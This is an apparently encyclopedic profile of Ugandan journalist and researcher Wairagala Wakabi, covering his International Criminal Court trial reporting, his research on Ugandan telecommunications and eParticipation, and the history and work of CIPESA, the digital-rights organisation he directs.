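# Wairagala Wakabi: journalist, researcher and executive director of CIPESA in Kampala

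## Wakabi's work as a journalist

Wairagala Wakabi is a Ugandan journalist and researcher who runs the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), established in Kampala in 2004. ICT policy is the laws, regulations and public decisions that govern information and communication technologies, such as telephones, the internet and data systems, including rules on who may run a mobile network. Digital rights are human rights, such as free expression, privacy and access to information, as they apply online and to digital systems. A government order to block social media involves both ICT policy and digital rights.

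The name appears in two orders. CIPESA's *Wairagala Wakabi, PhD*, a staff biography, has that order in its heading and "Dr. Wakabi Wairagala" in the text below, and re:publica's *Wairagala Wakabi*, a speaker profile for a technology conference, mixes them in the same way. His journalism and his master's thesis appear under Wairagala Wakabi. According to CIPESA, he has worked with the organisation since 2006 and holds a master's degree and a doctorate in informatics from Örebro University in Sweden, as well as an earlier degree from South Africa. The main dates are these:

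- March 2002: master's thesis in journalism and media studies at Rhodes University, South Africa
- 2006: a report from Uganda for the medical journal *The Lancet*, and the start of his work with CIPESA
- 2009: first known reports on the International Criminal Court, and a study of telecommunications in Uganda
- February 2011 to March 2021: signed reports for the International Justice Monitor, a website that follows war crimes trials
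- by September 2016: executive director of CIPESA

### Training and early reporting

Wakabi studied the press before he wrote the earliest journalism that survives under his name. In his thesis, *A Critical Analysis of the Coverage of Uganda's 2000 Referendum*, Wakabi (2002) examined how the state-owned *New Vision* and the privately owned *Monitor* covered the vote on whether to keep the "Movement" system, in which parties did not compete for power, or return to multiparty politics. He asked how far the press had driven debate and helped readers understand the choice, and what part it played in the country's move towards democracy.

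Wakabi used qualitative content analysis, closely reading and interpreting the coverage. The analysis drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea of the public sphere, a space in which citizens argue over common affairs and form opinions that can hold a government to account. It also drew on the sociology of news production, which explains what newspapers print by how newsrooms work, including their routines, their owners and the sources they depend on. Together, these theories let a researcher compare what the press should do for a democracy with the pressures on the people who produce the news.

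It is unclear whether Wakabi had worked in a newsroom by then. CIPESA's biographies list no newspaper employer, and a thesis about two newspapers is not evidence of having worked at either.

Wakabi's earliest dated article, *Condoms still contentious in Uganda's struggle over AIDS*, appeared in *The Lancet* in April 2006 and covered a dispute within Uganda's campaign against AIDS (Wakabi, 2006). Wakabi also reported that foreign money from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and from a United States government programme had allowed Uganda to buy more drugs than before.

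Two years later he reported for the same journal on Ethiopia's health extension workers, the community workers who bring basic care to rural areas. *Extension Workers Drive Ethiopia's Primary Health Care* (2008), a one-page article, opens with the scale of the scheme, which had thousands of workers, and then turns to critics who thought the training inadequate for many of the illnesses these workers encountered. An online library on the health workforce records nearly 24,000 visits to its summary of the article. It is not known whether anyone in Ethiopia's health service acted on the criticism.

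### Reporting on the International Criminal Court

Most of Wakabi's known journalism concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals in The Hague for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. He wrote first for the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), a non-profit news organisation that supports local journalists, and then for the International Justice Monitor. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal organisation funded by the investor George Soros's foundations, runs the International Justice Monitor and cooperated with IWPR on its weekly reports from the court's first trial.

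The earliest piece, *The Ntaganda Controversy* (Wakabi, 2009), is a commentary published on 16 March 2009. It argued that the Democratic Republic of Congo should arrest Bosco Ntaganda, a militia commander whom the ICC wanted for using child soldiers and who was living freely in the east of the country. Witnesses in another trial had just described Ntaganda ordering attacks on villages and keeping children as bodyguards. The Congolese government preferred to absorb his fighters into the national army for the sake of peace. Wakabi answered that peace could not last where victims had to watch an alleged perpetrator strike a deal with the state, and he called a failure to hand Ntaganda over "a travesty of international justice". The commentary was open advocacy, unlike his much more restrained trial reports, and IWPR attached a disclaimer to it.

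IWPR's note on that piece describes its author as a Ugandan journalist living in Sweden who filed daily updates from The Hague. These details help identify the journalist as CIPESA's director, who has the same unusual name, a journalism degree and two degrees from a Swedish university. The identification is an inference, because IWPR did not mention CIPESA and CIPESA's biographies leave out the court reporting, but the two accounts match closely and nothing in either conflicts with it.

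It is hard to establish how much he wrote. IWPR lists ten stories under his name from 8 May 2009 to 21 June 2010, but the list omits his March 2009 commentary. His daily updates are also hard to count because the 2010 Lubanga reports on International Justice Monitor carry the site's name instead of an author's. Signed reports appear there by February 2011, but the author archive mixes English originals with French translations, so it doesn't give a reliable total. As an indication of his pace, the site published eight of his reports in English and two in French between 13 June and 8 July 2019.

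The signed reports cover these cases:

| Accused | Position | Examples of Wakabi's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Lubanga | Congolese militia leader | Use of child soldiers (2009–10); reparations to victims (2018) |
| Jean-Pierre Bemba | Former Congolese vice-president | Trial testimony (2011–12); sentences for witness tampering (2018) |
| Bosco Ntaganda | Lubanga's deputy chief of staff | Opening of the trial (2015); conviction (2019); appeal (2021) |
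| Laurent Gbagbo | Former president of Côte d'Ivoire | Whether the ICC could still try Gbagbo's wife, Simone (2018) |

He also wrote in July 2019 about Germain Katanga, another Congolese militia leader, whom Congo was putting on trial at home.

Wakabi followed Ntaganda's case longer than any other. He had called for Ntaganda's arrest in 2009. Ntaganda surrendered at the United States embassy in Rwanda in 2013 and went on trial in 2015. Wakabi reported the conviction in July 2019. His last known report in English appeared on 31 March 2021, the day after appeals judges upheld all 18 convictions and the 30-year sentence, and a French version followed on 6 April.

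That final report, International Justice Monitor's *Appeals Judges Confirm Ntaganda’s ICC Conviction and 30-Year Sentence* (2021), goes through the disputed points of a long ruling in turn, and for most of them gives the defence argument and then the judges' answer. Defence lawyers said, for instance, that Ntaganda had been nowhere near the three child soldiers whose rape and sexual slavery formed part of the case. The judges replied that a commander need not be present to be responsible for a crime, though his whereabouts may help to show how much control he had over it. Wakabi also explained that the case mattered beyond Ntaganda because it was the first ICC trial in which a commander was charged with sexual violence against child soldiers in his own force. The report gives no sign that Wakabi had once campaigned for Ntaganda's arrest.

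### An example: the intermediaries in the Lubanga trial

From March to June 2010, Wakabi reported for IWPR on the trial of Lubanga, the alleged head of the Union of Congolese Patriots (UPC), which fought in the Ituri region of eastern Congo. Lubanga had been on trial since January 2009, accused of conscripting and using child soldiers in 2002 and 2003. Prosecutors used intermediaries to find witnesses in Ituri. In *Role of Intermediaries Questioned Again*, Wakabi explained that these were usually people from local non-governmental organisations who gathered information for a case. They knew the area and could work in places where fighting kept outsiders away, but prosecutors knew little about what intermediaries and witnesses said to one another in private.

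In *New Bribery Claims Revealed*, published on 13 March 2010, Wakabi reported the testimony of a man whose face and voice were disguised. The man said that an intermediary, "Mr X", had paid him to tell investigators he had been a child soldier in the UPC, and had asked him to persuade others in Bunia to say the same. According to the witness, Mr X did not sit in on the interviews in Kampala but came every evening to rehearse the next day's answers.

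The defence lawyer, Jean-Marie Biju-Duval, produced receipts, including one for 400 dollars for services and expenses and another for 700 dollars. The witness recognised his signature but could not confirm the amounts. The receipts are ambiguous evidence. They show payments, but a witness who travels abroad for interviews has real costs, and two of the receipts were headed "transport" and "loss of earnings".

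Wakabi put the prosecution's reply in the fifth paragraph, ahead of most of these details. The prosecutor Manoj Sachdeva called the witness a liar and pointed out that he had never said his story was false in interviews between 2005 and 2007. Any witness who swears that he lied before gives the court a reason to doubt him now, and readers of the report could see that this witness had supplied both the allegation and the objection to it.

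The next week, a witness who had appeared for the prosecution in June 2009, and had then said that he had lied to investigators, came back to give fresh evidence. He said that an intermediary used to visit his hotel before each meeting and tell him what to say. The investigators themselves, he said, "did not influence me in any manner", and he agreed that their payments had covered only travel, telephone calls and food. The prosecutor Nicole Samson read out his 2005 statement, which described his abduction, his training in a UPC camp and armed children guarding commanders. He now denied ever having served in the UPC. He said he had not read the statement before signing it because the intermediary had told him to claim that he had trouble with his eyesight.

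The same report covered a dispute over presiding judge Adrian Fulford's order that prosecutors disclose one intermediary's identity to the defence. Sachdeva, for the prosecution, objected that this would endanger intermediaries, their families and their employers, and make investigations in conflict zones even harder. The objection was serious, but so was the defence's need to know, since it could hardly test a claim of coaching without knowing who had done it.

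Wakabi's later stories followed the dispute as it developed. On 27 March a defence witness said he had posed as a former fighter to get food and money. In late May the defence was preparing to ask the court to end the trial for abuse of process, on the grounds that the prosecution's conduct had made a fair trial impossible. The story of 21 June reported testimony that helped the prosecution, from a witness who said most payments to intermediaries had gone on transport, living costs and communications. One of the accused intermediaries also answered the accusations in court. IWPR's *Intermediary Denies Coaching Witnesses*, which has no byline, reported him as saying that the children he dealt with had written down how they joined the armed groups long before they met any investigator, so he had no need to invent stories for them.

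The dispute led the judges to suspend the trial for three months in July 2010 because the prosecution would not immediately obey an order to identify an intermediary, according to International Justice Monitor (2012). Opinio Juris' *Someone Who Comes between One Person and Another* (2011) records that appeals judges later reversed the suspension. The trial judges rejected the defence's request to throw out the case, though Global Policy Forum, an organisation that monitors international institutions, noted that they had left open whether the prosecution had abused the process in some respects.

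The judges convicted Lubanga on 14 March 2012, and he served a 14-year sentence. However, they largely accepted the defence's complaint about the intermediaries. The ICC (2012) held that prosecutors should not have delegated their investigative work as they did, and that the conduct of three barely supervised intermediaries had made the evidence of a series of witnesses unsafe. In *Looking for the child soldier*, a scholarly article on the investigation, Jakšić counts nine people who testified as former child soldiers and finds that the judges believed none of them. The conviction therefore rested on other evidence.

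The matter that Wakabi followed week by week in 2010 turned out to be central to the judgment. That supports his choice of subject but does not prove every allegation he reported, because a court can find a witness unreliable without deciding which of the witness's accounts was false. There is no sign that the coverage affected the outcome, and the judges had heard the same testimony themselves.

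### Reporting while at CIPESA

Wakabi wrote almost all of this journalism after he joined CIPESA. The period from 2006 to the Ntaganda appeal report of March 2021 covers at least fourteen years, and he ran the organisation for the last four and a half. CIPESA's *Wairagala Wakabi* gives his post as executive director by September 2016. He was therefore already head of a policy organisation when he wrote the eight English reports of June and July 2019, which were on a different subject and for a different publisher.

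In *ICC Appeals Chamber confirms conviction and sentencing decision*, the Coalition for the ICC, a network of civil society organisations, referred readers to the 2021 report and named Wakabi as its writer.

It is not known how Wakabi combined journalism with his work for CIPESA. In March 2009 he was living in Sweden, and a year later he was reporting from The Hague. CIPESA says only that he has worked "with" it since 2006, which could mean a full-time post in Kampala or part-time research from abroad.

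## Research on telecommunications policy and online participation in Uganda

In 2009, about three years after joining CIPESA, Wakabi published a long study of Uganda's telephone market. He interviewed officials and critics, and quoted company memos as well as letters between the Treasury and parliament.

In *Bringing affordable telecommunications services to Uganda*, Wakabi (2009) asked why telephone calls were still too expensive for most Ugandans more than ten years after the government opened the market. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that campaigns for affordable internet access, published the report as part of a project that also covered Kenya and Rwanda. New undersea cables were just reaching East Africa, and APC wanted the region to learn from the mistakes of telephone reform before faster internet arrived.

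### The sale of Uganda Telecom and the duopoly

At the end of 1996 Uganda had 45,145 telephone lines, about one for every 480 people, and most of them were in Kampala. With the Communications Act of 1997, parliament set out to end the state monopoly by selling its telephone business, Uganda Telecom (UTL), and licensing a competitor. The Act put the sale first, but the government then had the law changed so it could license the competitor, the South African-owned MTN, in early 1998. It hoped that a rival would make UTL more efficient and easier to sell.

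The sale still attracted few bidders. Four firms qualified to bid in February 1998, but only Telekom Malaysia made an offer, and the talks failed, partly because of the Asian financial crisis. A second attempt later that year drew one bid, from a consortium that soon broke up. On the third attempt, the government sold 51% of UTL to a consortium called UCom for 33.5 million dollars, and the sale closed in mid-2000. By then MTN had been signing up customers for more than a year and a half.

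UCom's membership kept changing, and UTL lost 4.3 million dollars in 2006. When the company called for new capital that year, the finance ministry declined to put in the state's share of 12.9 million dollars. The government's stake fell from 49% to 31%, and a Libyan state investment company took control. Wakabi reported the Treasury's defence of the deal and the reply of Nathan Nandala Mafabi, chairman of parliament's public accounts committee, who called it "null and void". The chronology is not entirely clear, because Wakabi dated the official approval to March 2008 but quoted a company memo that had announced the new shareholding in April 2007.

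MTN and UTL also had five years' protection from new national competitors, starting in July 2000, while a third company, Celtel, could sell only mobile service. A duopoly gives both sellers less reason to cut prices, but the government believed that investors would avoid such a small market without protection. It had badly underestimated the market's size. MTN's licence required 89,000 new lines in five years, and the company had 363,000 subscribers by June 2003. The protection expired in July 2005, but the government did not fully open the market until January 2007. In the meantime, all three companies campaigned against new licences, arguing that Uganda could support no more than three profitable operators.

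Telephone subscriptions grew rapidly once the market opened, from 12 per 100 people in 2006 to 29 in December 2008, and five operators were running by May 2009. Wakabi warned that the subscription figures overstated how many people had a phone, because many Ugandans kept several SIM cards to avoid the higher price of calling another network. Many rural owners could afford only to receive calls or to "beep", ringing briefly and hanging up so that the other person would call back.

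### Taxes that worked against universal access

The average price of a one-minute prepaid call within the same network fell 23%, from 433 shillings in 2007 to 335 shillings (about 19 US cents) by July 2008. Wakabi attributed much of the fall to competition. The government charged 18% value added tax and 12% excise duty on mobile service, which he added together as 30%. If the 335 shillings included tax, about 77 shillings went to the state, so abolishing both taxes would have saved callers less than the 98 shillings that price cuts saved them in a single year. Wakabi did not make this comparison, but it suggests that the slow opening of the market had cost callers at least as much as the taxes did.

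Wakabi relied partly on the GSM Association for evidence that taxes did harm, though it represents mobile operators and so had an interest in lower taxes. It found that mobile service had spread more slowly in countries with taxes of 25–30%, such as Uganda and Kenya, than in Nigeria or Egypt. He also cited Eria Hisali of Makerere University in Kampala, who found that consumers bore most of the tax increases. But Uganda added 2.5 million subscribers in the year to June 2008 with the full 30% in force, which complicates his argument. The taxes may have limited poorer people's calls more than they limited subscriptions.

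The government was trying to reach those people through its universal access policy. Its Rural Communications Development Fund, financed mainly by a 1% levy on operators' revenues, had subsidised 316 public pay phones, internet cafés in 55 districts and training centres in 30. Wakabi reported criticism that the fund spent too much in district headquarters, which were mostly urban or semi-urban, and nothing on broadband.

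He and Alan Finlay put the contradiction more bluntly in *Milking a cow you don’t feed* (2009), an article for APC's news service. They accepted that "taxes are not bad things" and that the state should profit from telecommunications, but argued that Uganda was raising revenue at the expense of access for the poor. They were harsher than the report about the decision to license MTN first, which they attributed to the government's need for quick cash. They were also less careful, crediting the fund's 316 pay phones with taking Uganda past one pay phone per 1,000 people. Wakabi's report put the national total at 37,595, so the fund had paid for fewer than one in a hundred.

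Wakabi recommended lower taxes, a competition law, a stronger regulator and a rural fund that paid for broadband. In GISWatch's *Uganda*, the Women of Uganda Network, a civil society group, repeated the criticisms of the fund almost word for word. It credited them to a 2009 CIPESA report with a different title, which may be another version of Wakabi's study.

The government instead added taxes. In July 2018 it introduced a 1% tax on mobile money transactions and a charge of 200 shillings a day for using social media and similar services, according to the GSM Association (GSMA). Mobile handsets carried no import duty in 2009, but the duty was about 10% by April 2026, when Ecofin Agency reported that operators were asking parliament to abolish it on basic smartphones. In *New study digs into how tax policy shapes telecom sector growth* (2025), the regulator, the Uganda Communications Commission,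 described its review of how taxes affect the cost and use of communications, sixteen years after Wakabi had raised the matter.

### Research at Örebro University

Cheaper telephones alone would not give citizens a say in government. In an undated paper for CIPESA, written in 2009 or later when he was a research associate there, Wakabi compared Uganda's policies on public information with its practice and found a wide gap. Parliament had taken ten years to pass the access to information law that followed from the constitution, and the government was reluctant to apply it. Ministries' websites described services but did not offer them. The paper cited an article on electronic government by Åke Grönlund of Örebro University, who later became Wakabi's co-author.

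Wakabi's two Örebro degrees are in informatics, the study of information systems and how people use them. CIPESA lists his specialisation as e-government. His doctoral thesis, *Motivating eParticipation in Authoritarian Countries* (2016), is about eParticipation, citizens' use of digital technology to take part in civic and political matters, with officials or with one another. Examples include texting a complaint to a district office and arguing with neighbours on Facebook about the local school.

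Research in Western democracies had linked social media use with greater participation. Wakabi asked whether social media could also draw citizens into politics where open criticism is dangerous. Uganda was a hard test of this because its government, led by President Yoweri Museveni since 1986, had already ordered providers to block text messages, Facebook and Twitter to stop the opposition from organising protests.

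For *Citizens' Use of New Media in Authoritarian Regimes* (2015), Grönlund and Wakabi interviewed 116 internet users about how they took part in public life online and offline. They found that the incentives to participate online, such as low cost, security and anonymity, were hard to carry over offline. Most participation was between citizens, and even that was low. Participation directed at the government was negligible because people feared retribution.

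Focus groups with 56 Ugandans produced similar findings. Grönlund and Wakabi (2015), in *When SNS use Doesn't Trigger e-Participation*, included people who were active in political or interest organisations and people who were not. ("SNS" stands for social network sites.) This let them test the Civic Voluntarism Model, which explains political participation largely by people's resources, such as time, money and civic skills. Facebook was building civic skills but hardly increasing participation, even among people interested in politics. They doubted that anything they did online would change matters, and they feared reprisals for criticising the president. Wakabi's 2017 chapter, *When Citizens in Authoritarian States Use Facebook for Social Ties but Not Political Participation*, reached the same conclusion in very similar words, so it adds little independent support.

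The largest of the studies, *Citizen-to-Citizen vs. Citizen-to-Government eParticipation in Uganda* (2015), distinguished citizens' online discussions of public matters with one another from their online dealings with politicians and officials. Interviewers surveyed 322 internet users in nine districts between June and October 2014.

| | With other citizens | With politicians and officials |
|---|---|---|
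| Most common activity | Posting on social media (43%) | Seeking information and news (54%) |
| Main obstacles | Literacy (66%), language (62%), cost (59%) | Security concerns (61%), little confidence of a reply (45%), cost (38%) |

The difference lay more in what people did than in how many took part. Social media use with officials was just as common, at 43%, but following a politician's account is weak evidence of the follower's own views. Most respondents behaved as spectators. Although 88% agreed that digital tools made monitoring government programmes faster and more effective, only 31% used them to do so.

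The respondents were not typical Ugandans. All of them used the internet when only 23% of the population did, two-thirds had a university-level education, and 79% were aged between 18 and 34. The nine districts did not include Kampala. Oddly for such an educated group, they named literacy as the main obstacle to engaging with other citizens, though some may have been answering for Ugandans in general. Wakabi and Grönlund also acknowledged that fear could affect what people told an interviewer face to face. Still, the skew in the sample helps their main argument, because lack of skill was unlikely to be the main reason that young, educated people who were good at using social media kept away from officials.

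### Complaints that can work

Wakabi did find that eParticipation worked in social accountability, where citizens monitor public services and report failures. In *Enhancing social accountability through ICT*, Wakabi and Grönlund (2015) studied three Ugandan projects that took reports about schools, health services and roads by free telephone calls, text messages, email, blogs and radio talk shows. They found some good results and listed what had helped.

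In an interview for Örebro University's *Social media providing some ease in authoritarian Uganda*, Wakabi called complaints about public services "low-hanging fruit". A report that a hospital has no medicines, or that teachers arrive late, does not threaten the president. A junior official can accept it and pass it to a superior, and the government gains by appearing to care. Attacks on the president offer no such benefit and can lead to prosecution.

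People who complain about a hospital may still want protection, and anonymity gives them some. They can also report the problem to an intermediary, such as a civil society organisation, which keeps their identity secret and passes on the kind of criticism that the government tolerates. But this shifts some of the risk to the intermediary, and the state also harasses civil society organisations in Uganda.

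*Open Data for Achieving Better Health Outcomes* (Canares, Young and Verhulst) reports that CIPESA began promoting the use of ICT to monitor public services in Uganda in 2011. Wakabi was therefore recommending a method that his own organisation already promoted, which gave him close knowledge of it but also a reason to judge it favourably.

People can post even harmless complaints online only while the network is open. During the February 2016 election, the authorities blocked social media completely. This was an internet shutdown, a government-ordered block on the internet or on particular services. Örebro University reported that 1.5 million Ugandans had set up virtual private networks (VPNs) within two days. A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server elsewhere, so the local provider cannot see which sites the user visits or easily block them, but it does not hide the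 name on a Facebook account.

The university gave no source for the 1.5 million. The Wilson Center's *Bridging Digital and Democratic Spaces* later put the number of social media users in the whole country at 2.6 million, which makes the university's figure look high, though such counts may miss people whose VPNs make them appear to be abroad. The 1.5 million figure also does not measure political participation, since many people presumably just wanted to reach their friends or customers.

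Nilsson and Männikkö Barbutiu (2019), in *E-participation For Increased Citizen Engagement*, later studied a system much like the ones Wakabi recommended. The Toro Development Network, a non-governmental organisation in western Uganda, ran the platform, called "Me and My Leader". Citizens could comment on a website or send free text messages, and the organisation planned to publish reports based on what they sent. Nilsson spent almost two months working with the team, and the study drew on interviews with staff, journalists, local leaders and groups of villagers. The researchers concluded that success depended on the social and political context and on the platform's design and management, which supports Wakabi's view that access to technology is not enough. But they studied the platform as it was being introduced, too early to judge whether it made leaders act.

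Free text messages mattered because cost was a barrier. In a 2016 survey for the same project in Uganda and Kenya, participants spent an average of 17,500 shillings a month on the internet. The social media tax of 2018 applied whether people were reporting a pharmacy with no medicine or mocking the president, and it would have cost a daily user about 6,000 shillings a month, adding roughly a third to the average internet bill.

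Mirembe, Lubega and Kibukamusoke (2019), in *Using ICTs to enhance duty bearer accountability and transparency to citizens*, found more hopeful evidence in eastern and northern Uganda. Most respondents used technology to engage with leaders, and this made leaders more responsive. The sample was small and the figures are inconsistent, with 108 out of 120 people reported as 83.1% instead of 90%. Because respondents mostly used mobile phones and radio, the result does not contradict Wakabi's findings about Facebook.

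Karlsson and Adenskog (2024), in *Looking beyond “the tool itself”*, argue more broadly that research on eParticipation grew out of optimism about technology and democracy, and has concentrated on digital platforms while neglecting the political systems around them. This criticism applies less to Wakabi than to most, because he started from authoritarian rule and found that fear of it mattered more than skills and access. But his recommendation is harder to defend when one considers, as their approach requires, what purpose participation serves within a political system. Complaints about hospitals may improve the hospitals and, as Wakabi hoped, teach people that they can question those in power, but they may also help a government that silences its opponents look responsive. One-off interviews and questionnaires cannot show whether people who begin by reporting missing medicines go on to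 make political demands.

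## How CIPESA was founded and how it grew

CIPESA grew out of a complaint that rich countries were setting the rules for telephones and the internet with little input from poorer ones. In 2001 the G8, a group of large industrial countries, asked a task force how to bring developing countries into these decisions. The Department for International Development (DFID), then Britain's aid ministry, commissioned a study to help.

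In *Louder Voices*, MacLean, Souter and colleagues (2002) examined the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and ICANN, the non-profit corporation that oversees internet domain names. They also commissioned case studies of six countries, including Tanzania and Zambia. They found that developing countries often sent delegates to meetings but had little influence there, because governments, regulators and companies elsewhere had largely settled the questions beforehand.

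The study described five obstacles, including a lack of information. Officials found it hard to learn which issues were coming up, and internet access, printed publications and consultants' studies were expensive. Tanzanians interviewed for the study were not sure who represented their country at the WTO on trade in ICT services.

CIPESA traces its creation to this finding about the lack of information, which it calls a key barrier to ICT policymaking in Africa. But the study covered developing countries in general, and MacLean and colleagues heard more about weak national policymaking than about any other obstacle. Ministries did not coordinate, few countries had a strategy, and the public had little say. Better information alone would not have solved these problems. Still, they recommended a network of independent research institutes with a base in every developing region, and CIPESA broadly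 fits that description.

### A programme of bridges.org

DFID then paid for a three-year programme called Catalysing Access to ICTs in Africa (CATIA). Its nine components ranged from cheap satellite internet to community radio. One was meant to help Africans take part in international decisions, and in 2004 it led to the creation of CIPESA for East and Southern Africa and CIPACO for West and Central Africa.

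CATIA's best-documented success came from a different component and was not CIPESA's work. APC (2007) described how a Kenyan network, KICTANet, worked with the government on a national ICT policy and helped persuade the regulator to allow telephone calls over the internet.

CIPESA began as a programme of bridges.org, a non-profit based in South Africa, and had one address in Cape Town and another in the sociology department of Makerere University in Kampala. Its first policy commentary, *International ICT Policy Affecting East and Southern Africa* (2005), gives these details and lists Anthony Mugeere in Uganda and Joy Olivier in South Africa as contacts, but names no director. It is not known whether either of them was in charge.

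The first director on record is Vincent Waiswa Bagiire, whom CATIA (2005) announced as "a new director" of CIPESA in its November 2005 newsletter. However, his official biography from Uganda's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Mr. Bagiire Vincent Waiswa*, says he "established" CIPESA. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that CIPESA had been publishing for nine months when CATIA announced his arrival. He may have helped to turn the programme into a separate Ugandan organisation, but no known source describes how or when that happened. Another biography, the African Leadership Institute's *Vincent Waiswa Bagiire*, does not mention CIPESA.

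Bagiire, who directed CIPESA, was still speaking for it in 2007. He also served as chief executive of bridges.org. He later became a member of parliament, chairman of parliament's ICT committee and the most senior civil servant in Uganda's ICT ministry, whose policies CIPESA tries to influence.

Wakabi joined in 2006, two years after CIPESA was set up and at least a few months after Bagiire's appointment. No account of its founding describes him as involved. CIPESA lists a financial manager who has handled its money since 2005, so at least one colleague had been there longer. It is not known when Bagiire left, or whether anyone else led the organisation before Wakabi did.

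### From commentaries to internet freedom

CIPESA began by explaining international ICT policy. The 2005 commentary described what the policy was and why it mattered to anyone in Africa who made a telephone call, and it invited readers to reply by email. CIPESA followed it with a briefing and a series of commentaries on ICANN, and set up awards for journalists who wrote about these subjects.

CIPESA soon took a more combative position. In late 2006 the United Nations held the first Internet Governance Forum, in Athens, and CIPESA published a paper asking whether an "Internet Development Forum" would serve Africa better. Bagiire told APC in 2007 that a share in running the internet would not connect a single extra person. Most African countries had ten or fewer internet users per 100 people, compared with about 60 in Europe, so he wanted governments to concentrate on infrastructure, prices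 and local content.

This was an odd argument from an organisation created to get Africans into international negotiations. The year before, CIPESA had warned that outsiders were making decisions about access to technology in Africa without African input, which implies that governance and access are hard to separate. By Bagiire's account, the paper led the organisers to invite him onto a panel on access in Athens, but most of the responses came from civil society, while big African companies such as MTN took little part.

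Bagiire also thought that countries should hold their own forums first and bring the results to the global one. CIPESA has convened a Ugandan forum since 2008 and hosted the East African one in Kampala in 2010, according to CIPESA's *Internet Governance*. In 2011 it was part of a new network of organisations in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda that used technology to fight corruption and monitor public services. The first money came from Spider, a Swedish programme, according to CIPESA (2011).

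By then its purpose was changing. On an older *About us* page, CIPESA said it promoted ICT "in support of development and poverty reduction". In its current history, the same sentence ends with "good governance, human rights and livelihoods". The change brought CIPESA into more direct conflict with governments, because a ministry that welcomes advice on cheaper internet access may object to a report on its censorship.

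### The annual report and the forum

CIPESA's best-known work on that subject is a yearly report and a yearly forum, both of which began in 2014. The first report, *The State of Internet Freedoms in East Africa*, covered the region's policies and practices and was launched at the first forum, in Kampala. According to Citizen Lab's *CIPESA*, the launch drew leading people from the continent's ICT industry. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, was not a neutral source, since CIPESA belonged to its Cyber Stewards Network. The report and the forum later expanded from East Africa to the whole continent.

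CIPESA chooses a new theme for the report each year, and the method varies. For the 2024 edition, on technology and elections, researchers interviewed experts on digital rights, elections and technology, reviewed earlier studies, and analysed laws and policies in several countries. They concluded that voter registration systems and other digital tools had seemed likely to make elections cleaner, but that authoritarian governments had often used technology to hold on to power. The 2023 edition was a collection of essays looking back over ten years. Interviews and legal analysis are good for explaining how a government uses a law against its critics, but less useful for measuring whether a country has become freer since the previous edition, particularly when the theme has changed.

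The forum gives each report an audience. *Delegates Gather in Dakar for FIFAfrica24* (CIPESA, 2024) describes plans to launch that year's report at the close of the forum, which CIPESA held in Dakar with AfricTivistes, a network of African online activists. Shortly before the 2025 forum in Windhoek, *Digital Access As A Tool To Defend Democracy* (Nanfuka, 2025) used the 2024 report's findings on surveillance and disinformation to introduce the sessions on digital democracy. Nanfuka works for CIPESA, so this shows how the organisation reuses its own research but not whether others use it.

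CIPESA's *Annual Report 2023* has the fullest figures for a single forum. That year's was in Tanzania, with the government as a partner:

| Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa, 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Session proposals received | more than 350 |
| Sessions held | 39 |
| People registered | more than 1,300 |
| People attending in person | more than 450 |
| People given travel support | 210 |

Nearly half of those who came in person may therefore have had their travel paid for. Paying for travel lets people attend from organisations that could not afford the flight, but it also makes the forum expensive to run and dependent on donors. CIPESA now puts total participation at more than 10,000 over 12 forums, an average of more than 800. Judging by the 2023 figures, this total seems to include people who took part online.

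The effects of the forums are harder to show. CIPESA counted the 2023 forum as a victory, because Tanzania had recently been among the region's worst offenders and ministers from the region pledged there to keep the internet on. But Tanzania banned the use of virtual private networks without a permit that same year. In September 2025 its regulator suspended the online licence of JamiiForums, a popular discussion site, for three months. Uganda, where CIPESA has its office, has blocked Facebook since January 2021.

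The 2025 forum produced a declaration, which CIPESA's *The African Declaration on Digital Freedom and Democracy* (2025) presents as a statement of principles and commitments by digital rights groups and others who met in Windhoek. The declaration may give campaigners common demands, but it does not bind any government.

Some outside evidence suggests that people read the research. The Press Council of South Africa's *Digital authoritarianism a growing concern* summarised the 2024 report's methods and findings. CIPESA says that more than 72 platforms and organisations cited or drew on its research in 2025. Citations show that the research reaches people, but no known source shows that a government changed a law because of the annual report.

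### Parliament, the courts and training

CIPESA has also approached lawmakers directly, meeting 16 Ugandan members of parliament in July 2017 to discuss the then 12-year-old access to information law. The law requires every minister to report to parliament each year on citizens' requests for information and the reasons for any refusals. According to CIPESA, parliament had never received such a report or asked for one. One member admitted not having known about the law. This was the kind of national weakness that MacLean and colleagues had described in 2002, and a briefing paper could begin to address it. The members proposed pressing ministers for the missing reports, but it is not known whether ministers submitted any.

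In January 2023 Uganda's Constitutional Court struck down a section of the Computer Misuse Act that punished "offensive communication", which the authorities had used to silence critics. CIPESA welcomed the ruling in its 2023 annual report and said it had long supported efforts to remove the section. It later called itself a co-petitioner in a 2026 summary of its achievements, *Turning Digital Transformation into Rights-Respecting Governance*. Both descriptions could be true, but the later one gives CIPESA a much larger role in the victory.

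The victory was also incomplete because Parliament had amended the Act in October 2022, creating new offences, including a vaguely worded "misuse of social media". CIPESA and other groups challenged the amendments, and CIPESA says the court has since found provisions on social media use and online speech unconstitutional too. In a separate case, the High Court allowed CIPESA and two international organisations, Access Now and ARTICLE 19, to give expert opinions on the human rights risks of Uganda's digital identity system. The judge noted the significance of their arguments on privacy and exclusion. This is better evidence of CIPESA's standing than its own claims, though it doesn't mean those arguments prevailed.

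In Kenya, CIPESA joined the Bloggers Association of Kenya and others in a case against internet shutdowns. On 14 May 2025 the High Court barred further interference with internet access until it decided the case. Nanfuka described this as a landmark ruling that shutdowns were unconstitutional, but CIPESA later called it an interim order, which would leave the main question open. Despite the order, the messaging service Telegram was blocked in Kenya around the anniversary of the June 2024 protests.

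In 2023 CIPESA taught staff of the Ethiopian Human Rights Commission about digital rights, surveillance and artificial intelligence (AI). It also assessed the digital security of up to 157 Ugandan organisations, including media houses, and rated most of them as high risk. In 2025 it gave training and tools to 1,320 people from more than 150 civil society organisations. Of the organisations that received help with digital security, 72% reported that they could manage risks better. This result is encouraging, but it is self-reported, and CIPESA has not published a comparison with similar organisations that had no training.

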